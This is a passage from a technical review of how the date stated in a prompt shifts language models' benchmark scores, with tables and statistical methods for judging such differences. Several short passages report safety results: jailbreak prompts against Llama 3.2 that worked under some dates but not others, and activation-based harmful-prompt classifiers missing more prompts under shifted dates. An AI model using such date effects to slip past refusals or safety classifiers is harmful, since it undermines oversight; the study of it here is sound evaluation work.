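Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models on four kinds of task. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The models also solved school maths problems from GSM8K, wrote Python functions for HumanEval, and translated English into German, Finnish and Czech. This table gives the difference between each model's best and worst date, in percentage points except for the last column:

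| Model | Multiple choice, average of three sets | GSM8K | HumanEval | Czech translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.88 | 9.85 | 7.32 | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.22 | 7.58 | 5.49 | 1.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.22 | 8.33 | 6.71 | 1.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.14 | 3.03 | 3.66 | 1.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.11 | 6.06 | 2.44 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.85 | 4.55 | 1.83 | 1.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.75 | 3.03 | 1.83 | 0.58 |
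| gpt-oss 20B | 3.46 | 12.88 | 7.32 | 2.66 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 4.03 | 14.42 | 6.71 | 2.84 |
| Average | 2.52 | 7.75 | 4.81 | 1.88 |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference text. Researchers often report progress in fractions of a BLEU point, so a difference of 2.84 could easily change which of two systems looks better. The average differences for German and Finnish were smaller, at about 1.6 and 1.5.

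Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The largest difference on any multiple-choice set was 6.06 points, for gpt-oss 120B on GPQA. However, the model could not reason before answering these questions, and without a date in the prompt it got only 32.3% of them right. Guessing among four options would give 25%. When a model is this close to guessing, a small change to the prompt could change many of its answers.

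The difference between the best and worst dates of the year exaggerates how much a benchmark score would usually change between two days, because it compares only the two extremes. On MMLU, the best and worst dates for Llama 3.1 8B were 2.11 points apart, but the standard deviation across all dates was only about half a point.

The GSM8K figures probably come from about 132 questions, a tenth of the dataset, although the paper lists all 1,319 and mentions no subset. With 132 questions, scores can differ only by multiples of 1/132. Eight of the nine differences in the table are such multiples, rounded to two decimals (for example, 9.85% is 13/132 and 12.88% is 17/132). The ninth, 14.42%, is close to 19/132, which is 14.39%. Only about one in 76 two-decimal percentages is a rounded multiple of 1/132, so eight matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. If this inference is right, the largest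 difference is about 19 questions.

Similarly, seven of the nine MMLU differences are multiples of 1/285, which would fit a test of five questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The HumanEval differences are all consistent with a test on its full set of 164 problems. Scores on smaller sets vary more, which may partly explain why the GSM8K differences are so much larger than the others.

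The longer answers were sampled, which may also have added to the differences. Even with a fixed seed, once a new date changes one token, the same random numbers apply to different text, so the rest of the answer is much like a new random sample. Changing only the seed might have changed the scores just as much, but the paper does not report this comparison. The multiple-choice results do not have this problem, because they involved no sampling.

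### No date is consistently better

In the multiple-choice results, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found little evidence of dates that are generally good for models and that testers could agree to use. When they compared the same model's scores on two datasets, both scores were above or both were below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, where chance would give 50%. The result was also 51% when they compared two models on the same dataset.

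They also checked whether accuracy rose or fell over the year. Across the 27 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between date and accuracy had a median of 0.02 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. With 366 dates, a correlation of 0.53 would almost never arise if each day's score varied independently, so at least one model's accuracy on one dataset seems to have drifted as the stated date moved through 2024. The drift may come from a few uncertain questions in that dataset, since the dates that gave higher accuracy on one dataset did not tend to do so on another.

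Adding five worked examples to the prompt made little difference. The average gap between the best and worst dates on the multiple-choice sets was 2.27 points with examples and 2.52 without.

### The week with GPT-5.1

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, the only commercial model in either study's date comparisons, on the multiple-choice sets in the December 2025 experiment. They turned off its reasoning and set the temperature to 0. Its accuracy varied by up to 4% on GPQA, or about eight questions if they used all 198.

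This test could not separate the effect of the date from the effects of other changes to OpenAI's service. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that a fixed version of GPT-4o, given identical prompts for the same physics task, varied in accuracy with both the day of the week and the hour. A hidden date could explain differences between days, but not between hours of the same day. GPT-5.1's identical scores within each day suggest that it was steadier, although the GPT-4o test used a temperature of 1, which adds random variation. The GPT-5.1 result is therefore good evidence that scores can change from day to day, but weaker evidence that the date caused the change.

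### Flips between pairs of dates

Zahran and colleagues tested six open models on 96 items each from MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. The MMLU items came from only four subjects: abstract algebra, anatomy, astronomy and business ethics. For each model and benchmark, they compared every pair among nine dates from 2024 to 2026. The median flip rate was 6.6%, and the highest was 23.7%.

The total scores changed much less, by a median of 2.3 percentage points. Suppose a test has 96 items, and a new date turns 12 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The flip rate is 20/96, or about 21%, but accuracy changes by only 4/96, or about 4 points. SmolLM3's results on HumanEval were close to this, with 20.5% of items flipping and the score changing by 3.5 points.

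Consecutive days produced a median flip rate of 4.3%. For comparison, the researchers also kept the date fixed and reduced the batch size from 32 to 8, which gave a median of 4.2%. The table shows each model's average over the four benchmarks:

| Model | Flips, one day apart | Flips, two plausible dates | Flips, new batch size | Final text differs, two plausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.2% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 68% |
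| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.0% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 6.1% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 8.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 81% |

Only the two Llama models clearly flipped their answers on more items when the dates were further apart. To see why, Zahran and colleagues measured how much each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 shifted a model's token probabilities from their values at a baseline date in mid-2026. For the Llama models, the month explained 41–63% of the variation in the size of the shift. January dates shifted Llama 3.2's probabilities five times as much as its median date did. For Mistral Small, the year explained 83–95% of the variation.

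January is close to the December 2023 cutoff in Llama's template but also far from the July baseline, and the researchers could not tell which mattered. A larger shift did not reliably mean lower accuracy. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no plausible date they scored made any model significantly less accurate than its baseline date.

Some pairs of dates still produced large gaps. The researchers compared accuracy across the original nine dates plus the six that shifted each model's output most, and found the largest gap between any two. The median of these largest gaps was 6.2 points. The widest was on IFEval, where gpt-oss scored 49.0% under one date and 72.9% under another. At the lower-scoring date, 42 of its 96 attempts never reached a final answer, compared with 28 at the baseline date.

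These largest gaps allow a rough comparison between the two studies, which share two models and three benchmarks. The table leaves out MMLU, because Zahran and colleagues used only four of its subjects and had the models write out their answers:

| Model and benchmark | Gap over all of 2024, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Gap over 15 dates in 2024–2026, Zahran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 9.85 | 6.2 |
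| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 7.32 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss 20B, GSM8K | 12.88 | 4.2 |
| gpt-oss 20B, HumanEval | 7.32 | 5.2 |

The whole-year gaps are larger partly because they cover more dates. If scores varied independently from date to date, the gap between the best and worst of 366 dates would be about 1.7 times the gap for 15. That would account for the Llama result on GSM8K, but the gpt-oss gap on GSM8K is three times as large. Sampling may explain some of the rest, because Zahran and colleagues used greedy decoding.

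### Changes that the score misses

Accuracy doesn't capture changes from one wrong answer to another. On MMLU and GSM8K, Zahran and colleagues found that the model's chosen option or final number changed on about 1.4 times as many items as switched between right and wrong. The text of the final answer changed far more often, differing in a median of 62% of cases even between consecutive days.

Many of these changes in wording are harmless, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 as a judge to compare answers to the same IFEval prompt under different dates. They did not tell the judge which answer came from which date, and they showed it each pair in both orders. They counted a winner only if the judge chose the same answer both times. When the tested model gave a final answer under both dates and the answers differed, the judge picked a winner in 61–73% of comparisons, depending on the tested model.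 It picked no winner in any of the 12 control comparisons between identical answers.

This result shows that many of the differences were large enough for a judge to prefer one answer. It does not show that the date made the answers worse, because two answers to an identical prompt might also differ in quality. A judge's verdicts can also change between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge used in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers, under identical conditions. The verdict changed in 43.4% of cases where the answers had been tied, but in only about 5% where one had been clearly better. Requiring the same verdict in both orders should remove some of these unstable verdicts.

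In the safety tests by Zahran and colleagues, no plausible date significantly changed how often any model refused harmless requests. But of the prompts that got Llama 3.2 to give harmful answers under one date, 15–32% no longer did so under another plausible date.

### Is the date special?

Other small changes, including the change of user location mentioned earlier, have effects of about the same size as a new date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared several of them using the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of change, they divided the standard deviation of the accuracy by its mean:

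| What changed | Number of settings | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Date | every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48% |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than batch size, while Zahran and colleagues found that a one-day change flips about as many items as a new batch size. These results are compatible because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the standard deviation over a whole year, which includes dates that are far apart, and for Llama models these have larger effects than consecutive days. For Llama 3.1 8B, a one-day change flips 3.6% of items, a new batch size flips 4.7%, and a change between two plausible dates flips 6.3%. So for this model, whether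 the date matters more than batch size depends on how far apart the dates are.

For the four models from other developers, the three flip rates are roughly equal. The conclusion that the date matters more than other small changes may therefore be specific to Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which the two were compared. The margin was also small. At about 67% accuracy, the standard deviation was about 0.5 percentage points across dates and 0.4 across batch sizes, a difference of less than one question if the set had 285. Eight batch sizes are too few to estimate the spread well.

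More precise arithmetic can remove the effect of batch size, but not the effect of the date. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tested the small Qwen2.5 0.5B model with batch sizes of 1 and 32 and compared the most probable token at 32,640 steps. The token changed at 320 steps with bf16, a common 16-bit number format, at 45 steps with fp16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits, and at none with 32-bit numbers.

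In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) found the same kind of rounding effect with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Sending the same 3,380 requests in a different order put them into different batches, which changed the text of 29% of the answers and flipped 1.72% of the items. When Rane switched to software that performs each request's arithmetic in the same order whatever else is in the batch, every text stayed the same. That software would not remove the effect of a date swap, because the two prompts are different and could produce different answers even with exact arithmetic.

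Rewording the question can have a much larger effect than changing the date. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used a language model to replace words in MMLU questions with synonyms. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points across 23 models. Changing the sentence structure but keeping the words lowered it by 1.64 points.

These edits mostly lowered scores, while a new date can raise or lower them. Part of the average fall of 7.72 points came from synonyms that made the questions harder. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which could reasonably confuse a model.

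### What irrelevant text does

The closest evidence about other irrelevant material comes from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026). They put about 10,000 tokens of words made from random letters before each question. They tested eight recent models, most of them commercial, on two multiple-choice and two open-ended question sets, each with up to 500 questions.

For each question, a model answered 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, twice for each of ten different texts. The effect on question i is

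Δᵢ = accuracy with irrelevant text − accuracy without it

The researchers define instability as the average of |Δᵢ|. Like the average absolute change used in fairness tests, this measure prevents gains and losses from canceling out and includes partial changes in the chance of being right.

With only 20 answers in each group, some difference would appear even if the made-up words had no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor by drawing both groups from the answers without irrelevant text, then subtracted it from the observed instability. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the observed instability was 6.7% and the noise floor was 2.1%, which leaves 4.6%. The model's overall accuracy fell by only 2.1 points.

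Here are the adjusted results for three models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA:

| Model | Test | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPQA | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | MMLU-Pro | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
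| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

As with dates, gains on some questions mostly cancelled losses on others, but overall accuracy sometimes shifted. On GPQA, irrelevant text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 8.5 points, and its instability of 13.6% was the highest in the study.

A date line is much shorter than 10,000 tokens, but Zhang and colleagues found noticeable instability with contexts of only ten tokens. Longer contexts generally increased the instability. A date swap is probably a milder change than adding even a short piece of text, because it only replaces one date with another.

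Which questions were affected depended mostly on the model. Each model's own changes on MMLU-Pro were fairly repeatable, but the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. For GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text, such as web pages and random tokens, tended to affect some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37. If dates work the same way, some answers that change with the date should also change after a control edit. Neither date study reports this comparison, which would directly test whether the date affects different questions from other small changes.

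Training may be one source of this general sensitivity. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that developers might use a fixed system prompt when they fine-tune a model to follow instructions, so any later change to that prompt is unfamiliar to the model. Zhang and colleagues found higher instability in the fine-tuned versions of two open models than in the originals, though they did not test that explanation. For Qwen3.5 9B, instability rose from 3.7% to 6.3%.

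### Why some answers change

Most of the evidence supports the near-tie explanation given earlier. In the MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all nine models gave their chosen options a lower average probability on the questions where the date changed the answer:

| Model | Answer never changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1% | 47.6% |
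| Gemma 3 4B | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 98.8% | 64.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 95.8% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 91.6% | 50.1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 99.5% | 76.5% |

When a Gemma model's chosen option has an average probability of 89%, the date must sometimes shift the probabilities a long way for the answer to change, because another option has to become more probable than the original on at least one date. These models also tend to be overconfident. Gemma 3 4B got only 54% of MMLU right without a date, yet it gave the options it chose on the stable questions a probability of over 99%, so 89% is relatively low for this model.

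Other small changes also flip answers most often when the model is uncertain. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small edits to French questions and found that, in all six models, right answers most often became wrong where the two leading options had been closest in probability. Rane measured the gap between the two most probable tokens throughout each answer, then scored the answer by one of its smaller gaps. The tenth of items with the lowest scores accounted for 70% of the flips caused by changes to the serving software that should not affect the answers.

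A model's uncertainty can help predict which answers might change, but not in which direction. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty and the effect of irrelevant text using separate sets of answers. Uncertainty had a correlation of 0.21 with the size of the effect and almost none with its direction, which helps explain why gains and losses nearly cancel in the total score.

In a long answer, a near-tie can occur at any step. At the bf16 rate in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, about 1% of steps change when the batch size does. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one change in an answer of 100 tokens would be

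1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Most of these changes are harmless because a solution can use different words and still reach the right number. But in one of Rane's examples, two answers to a GSM8K problem were identical for the first 46% of the text, then one included an extra word when restating part of the problem and ended with 13 instead of the correct 26. Longer mathematical derivations had the highest flip rates in Rane's study, at about 5–7% for changes to the serving software, compared with at most 0.4% on MMLU.

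Answer length also seems to explain the large GSM8K differences in the date study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues better than mathematics does. In that study, the models wrote out their solutions to GSM8K but not to MMLU. Zahran and colleagues had models write answers to both, and the largest gap between two plausible dates was smaller on GSM8K than on MMLU for all six models.

The two kinds of study found opposite effects of step-by-step reasoning. It made Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy vary more from date to date, but Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4.1's instability from irrelevant text on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%. The studies used different models and added different text, but the difference in measures probably matters too. The date study used one answer per question for each date, so a different opening to the response could change the result. Zhang and colleagues averaged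 20 answers, which reduces this random variation. Reasoning could therefore make a single answer more sensitive to a small change in the prompt while making the model's average accuracy on the question steadier.

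## How large a difference should be tolerated?

Changing the date almost always changes something in a model's output, so a tester needs a rule for which changes to accept. The rule has to cover whether the outputs differ at all, whether they differ more than they would after a rerun or a control edit, and whether the difference is large enough to matter. The last two need separate checks because a worrying difference can come from the model's usual instability, and a difference caused by the date can be too small to matter.

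### When outputs should be identical

Identical text is too strict a standard for essays, explanations and most code. In the study by Zahran and colleagues, the length of the final answer differed between two plausible dates by an average of 5% for Mistral Small and 27% for SmolLM3. Every model, including those that rarely switched between right and wrong answers, would fail a test that required identical text.

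An exact match is the right standard when a run is repeated with greedy decoding and the same date. It also suits outputs that another program will use directly, such as a final number, a file name or a database query.

Sometimes a single word decides whether a response passes. One IFEval prompt asked for an explanation that had to include the word "lacking". With a 2026 date, IBM's Granite wrote that training can be "lacking in convergence" and passed. With a date in the year 1300, it wrote that early systems "lacked stability" and failed because it hadn't used the exact word, although the two phrases mean much the same.

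Even when a test compares only final numbers, the software that extracts them from the answers can create differences of its own. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's GSM8K solutions, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a new date makes a model write "12 apples" instead of "12", a poor extraction rule could record a flip even though the answer is still right.

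### Counting flips in both directions

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the tester can sort the items into a table with four cells:

| | Right under the second date | Wrong under the second date |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the first date | a | b |
| Wrong under the first date | c | d |

If there are n items in total, then

flip rate = (b + c)/n

accuracy difference = (b − c)/n

The accuracy difference is positive when the second date lowers the score. The items in cells a and d don't count toward b or c, so they don't show which date gives the higher score.

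McNemar's test uses only the flips. If neither date is better overall, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often b + c fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did:

p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

with a maximum of 1. When Zahran and colleagues moved gpt-oss on IFEval from its baseline date to 2 February 2024, 22 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The score fell by 12.5 points, but p was 0.050, so even this fall was only borderline evidence before any correction for the other dates they tried. With five flips or fewer, the test cannot reach the 5% level at all, because five flips in the same direction give p = 0.0625.

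With enough items, the test can detect very small changes. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.0000169 for an accuracy drop of 0.79% in a model altered to lower its running costs. The paper uses a one-sided test, which can detect only a loss. A date-swap test should usually be two-sided, since either date could give better results.

McNemar's test can miss a large change in behaviour if the flips balance. Singh compared original models with versions compressed to use less memory. On one MMLU subject with 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. The score was unchanged and p was 1, although a third of the items had flipped. A tester should therefore report the flip rate beside the accuracy difference.

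### What undirected flips do to a score

Even when each flip is equally likely to go either way, flips rarely cancel exactly, so the total score still changes. With 96 items and a flip rate of 6.6%, about 6.3 items flip, and the standard deviation of b − c is √6.3, or about 2.5 items. Dividing by 96 gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for the accuracy difference. The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, or 2.1 points.

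These are the median conditions in the study by Zahran and colleagues, where the median difference was 2.3 points. For SmolLM3 on HumanEval, where 20.5% of items flipped, the same calculation predicts an average difference of 3.7 points, and the observed figure was 3.5. Undirected flips can therefore explain nearly all of the typical movement in these scores, and a gap of 2 points on 96 questions is no reason to think one date is better than the other.

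McNemar's test can also show whether changing the date causes more flips than a rerun or a control edit does on the same items. The tester compares the number of items that flip only under the new date with the number that flip only under the rerun or control edit, instead of counting right and wrong answers.

Zahran and colleagues ran 200 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless and harmful requests that look alike, and recorded whether each model refused, answered or reached no final answer. When they swapped one plausible date for another, an average of 14.0% of gpt-oss's outcomes changed. When they kept the date fixed and put the prompts into different batches, 9.0% changed. For SmolLM3, the figures were 10.2% and 8.0%. Each batch figure comes from one rerun of the 200 prompts, so it has a margin of error of about 4 points. The date may affect gpt-oss more than batching alone does, but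 the evidence for this in SmolLM3 is very weak.

### Why the gap between the best and worst dates is so large

A test of more dates will usually find a larger gap between the best and worst, even if no date is special. If scores vary independently from date to date and follow a normal distribution, the expected gap depends on the number of dates as follows:

| Number of dates | Expected gap between best and worst, in standard deviations |
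|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.69 |
| 7 | 2.70 |
| 15 | 3.47 |
| 30 | 4.09 |
| 100 | 5.02 |
| 365 | 5.9 |

The gap over a year is thus about five times the average gap between two dates. On HumanEval, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the gap over 2024 averaged 4.81 points. Dividing by 5.9 gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and multiplying that by 1.13 gives an average gap between two randomly chosen dates of 0.9 points, or only one or two of the 164 problems.

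The estimate may be a little low. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the yearly gap was only about 4 times the standard deviation, rather than the 5.9 expected from a normal distribution, perhaps because only a few questions ever change. With a ratio of 4, the average gap between two dates on HumanEval would be 1.4 points.

The yearly gap still shows how far someone could raise a score by choosing the date, but comparing it with a gap based on fewer settings is misleading. If the date and the type of graphics processor had equal effects, the gap over 366 dates would still be about 3.5 times the gap over three processors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing standard deviations, which do not grow systematically with the number of settings.

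### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result does not show that the date has no effect, because the test may have had too few items to detect one. Zahran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out small losses with 96 items. They also fine-tuned models on data that differed only in the prompts' dates. A judge preferred the model trained with the altered date 14 times and the one trained with the baseline date 16 times, with 66 ties. The p-value was 0.86, but they did not claim that the models were equivalent. Thirty decisions, excluding ties, are too few to show equivalence, since the altered-date model's true share of wins could be anywhere from about 28% to 66%.

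To show that a difference is small, the tester needs an equivalence test, usually two one-sided tests (TOST). The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, m. The null hypothesis of one test is a loss of m or more, and that of the other is a gain of m or more. If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the true difference lies between −m and +m.

There is a simpler way to get the same result. Let D be the observed accuracy difference and SE its standard error. The tester calculates the 90% confidence interval,

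D ± 1.645 × SE

and checks whether all of it lies between −m and +m. For small differences, SE is approximately √(flip rate/n).

With 96 items and a flip rate of 6.6%, the interval extends 4.3 points on either side of D. Even identical scores would therefore not establish equivalence within ±4 points. With a margin of ±5, only identical scores would pass, because a difference of one item would shift the interval by 1.04 points and push one end past the margin.

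Singh applied both kinds of test to public evaluation results for compressed models. Among 1,398 comparisons of older models, 68 passed an equivalence test at ±2 points and 371 showed a significant difference by McNemar's test. Another 967 did neither, so they did not show whether compression had made an important difference. Eight comparisons are counted twice because they both passed the equivalence test and showed a significant difference. In those cases the difference was probably real but smaller than 2 points.

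### How many items a test needs

Suppose that the date has no effect on average accuracy, and the tester wants an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. The test passes if D is closer to zero than m − 1.645 × SE. When the true difference is zero, D falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The margin must therefore be at least

m = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE ≈ 2.93 × SE

Substituting √(flip rate/n) for SE and solving for n gives

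n ≈ 8.56 × flip rate/m²

For a flip rate of 6.6% and a margin of ±2 points, this is 8.56 × 0.066/0.02², or about 1,400 items. A margin of ±5 points needs about 230. The table includes the average flip rates of the steadiest and least steady models tested by Zahran and colleagues:

| Flip rate | Items for ±1 point | Items for ±2 points | Items for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (Mistral Small) | 2,300 | 580 | 93 |
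| 6.6% (median) | 5,700 | 1,400 | 230 |
| 15.9% (SmolLM3) | 13,600 | 3,400 | 540 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many items. The smallest number in the table, 93, is only a rough guide because two or three flips are too few for a normal approximation.

Singh's formula for compressed models is the same except that it uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. For a flip rate of 6.6% and a margin of ±2 points, it gives about 1,020 items, which is too few for the stated 80% chance of passing. When the true difference is zero, the test can fail because D is too high or because D is too low, but Singh's formula accounts for only one of these. With 1,020 items, the chance of passing would be 60%. Singh's published item counts should therefore be about 39% higher.

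All these figures assume a true difference of zero. If one date really were 1 point worse, a test with a margin of ±2 points would need about 4,100 items, because the true difference would already be half the margin.

Using the same items under both dates greatly reduces the number of items needed. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a margin of ±2 points would take about 9,000 items per date with separate sets, instead of 1,400. The saving is smaller for unstable models.

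A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many items a test needs. Among the compressed models in Singh's study, the median flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, although GPQA is harder. A tester should first estimate the flip rate in a small pilot. At a flip rate of 6.6%, the 164 problems of HumanEval can support a margin of about ±5.9 points, the 1,319 problems of GSM8K about ±2.1, and the 14,042 questions of MMLU about ±0.6.

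### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether automatic scores for summaries agreed with human ratings equally well before and after machine translation. With a margin of 0.05 on the correlation, 56% of the comparisons passed. With a margin based on the standard deviation among individual experts, only 17% did. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), all 28 pairs formed from eight models with similar ratings were equivalent within ±5 points, but only 24 were equivalent within ±3.

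The tester should choose the margin before seeing the results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

A margin stated in advance can still be too wide. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) set a margin of ±10 points for the difference in accuracy between English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. The observed differences ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and the paper concluded that accuracy was equivalent. But the best and third-best models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, were only 7.6 points apart on the English puzzles. A margin that could count them as equivalent is too wide for many purposes.

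The margin should come from the consequences of a change. These are reasonable starting points, not established standards:

| Use | Measure | Possible margin |
|---|---|---|
| Code that people will run | Share of programs with a security flaw | An increase of less than 0.5 points |
| General coding or arithmetic | Accuracy | ±2 points |
| Comparing two models | Accuracy | Less than half the gap between them |
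| Rewriting | Average rating from 1 to 5 | ±0.2 |
| Length of answers | Average length | ±10% |

If a company's model writes 10,000 programs a day, a 0.5-point increase in the share that are flawed means 50 more flawed programs a day. A decrease would be welcome, so the tester only has to rule out an increase, and a single one-sided test is enough. Singh's formula, which uses 0.842, is correct for this case. If 1% of programs switch between safe and flawed, ruling out a 0.5-point increase takes about 2,500 tasks. The company also needs a limit on the total share of flawed programs, because a model that writes many flawed programs under both dates could pass this test.

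When failures are rare, a serious change can look small in percentage points. Zahran and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect harmful prompts from Llama 3.2's internal activity. One type of classifier missed an average of 2.4% of harmful prompts at the date used in training, but 3.7–4.4% at the eight plausible dates that shifted the model's output most. The increase was at most 2 points, but the number of missed prompts rose by about 54–83%.

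When two models have close scores, it may be impossible to show that a date changes their accuracy by less than a small margin. Without a date in the prompt, the two best models in the MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored 83.3% and 82.6%. To be sure that their order stays the same, the tester could let each score move by no more than just under 0.35 points, half the gap between them. At a flip rate of 6.6%, showing that a score stays within this margin would take about 46,000 items, more than three times as many as MMLU contains, so it would be better to report the models as tied.

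Length and style can usually have wider margins. Lynch's "winter break" result was highly significant, but the December answers were only about 3.4% to 6.5% shorter than the May answers (90% interval). With a margin of ±10%, the two sets would have counted as equivalent in length. That conclusion is sensible if a slightly shorter program works just as well, which a separate test would have to establish.

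For ratings and lengths, the tester replaces the flip rate in the sample-size formula with the variance of the paired differences. If the differences between ratings of the same prompt under two dates have a standard deviation of 0.8, a margin of ±0.2 requires about 140 prompts. The tester can use human disagreement to help set this margin, as Braun and colleagues did, because a difference smaller than the usual disagreement between two careful readers is unlikely to bother a user.

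A tolerance based on the model's usual error, like DeepTest's, makes sense for individual outputs but not for the total score, where it would give an unstable model a wider margin just for being unstable.

### Many dates and tasks

A tester who compares many dates will find some that look bad by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Zahran and colleagues made 192 comparisons between a baseline and randomly chosen plausible dates. The smallest p-value was 0.035, for a loss of 9.4 points by SmolLM3 on MMLU on 10 January 2024. Multiplying 0.035 by 192 gives 6.7, so the loss is not statistically significant after the correction.

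The Holm correction is slightly more powerful. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Braun and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results and remains valid when the tests are related. This method is reasonable for finding dates to examine further.

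The number of comparisons should include every comparison the tester could have reported, though it is sometimes hard to decide which those are. In the largest gap Zahran and colleagues report between two plausible dates, gpt-oss got 47 of 96 IFEval items right under one date and 70 under the other. They also report that no pair of dates flipped more than 32 of these items between right and wrong. The most even split consistent with both facts is 27 flips one way and 4 the other, so p is at most about 0.00003.

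The 15 dates make 105 pairs, and multiplying the p-value by 105 to correct for that many comparisons still gives less than 0.004. That is good evidence that the date affected gpt-oss on this benchmark. But if the correction covers all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the corrected p-value could be as high as 0.09. A tester should also decide in advance which comparisons the correction will cover.

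Small tests cannot confirm that any date is bad once the results are corrected for a whole year of dates. With 366 comparisons, a date needs at least 14 flips, all in the same direction, to be significant at the 5% level. A test with 96 items and a 6.6% flip rate produces only about six flips per date.

Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons when the claim is that every date is within the margin, because every date must pass and a single failure defeats the claim. However, testing more dates gives a good model more chances to fail. For eight dates and a margin of ±2 points, about 2,500 items are enough to give a model with no date effect at least an 80% chance of passing all eight tests.

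### Several answers to the same prompt

McNemar's test and the sample-size formula treat items as independent, which repeated answers to one prompt are not. If ρ is the correlation between the differences that a date swap produces in repeated answers to the same prompt, then k prompts with r pairs of answers each are worth only about

kr/(1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent pairs. For 80 prompts, 10 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the 800 pairs are worth about 216.

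Averaging by prompt first avoids this problem. So does a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole prompts at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result. Zahran and colleagues used this bootstrap for their median flip rate of 6.6% and got a 95% interval of 5.1–7.8%. The interval covers uncertainty about the prompts, but not about the choice of models or dates. Questions that share a passage also need to be averaged or resampled together, because misreading the passage can change several answers at once.

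### A decision rule

Once a tester has followed the earlier procedure, with the correction for multiple comparisons also chosen in advance, the decision takes three steps:

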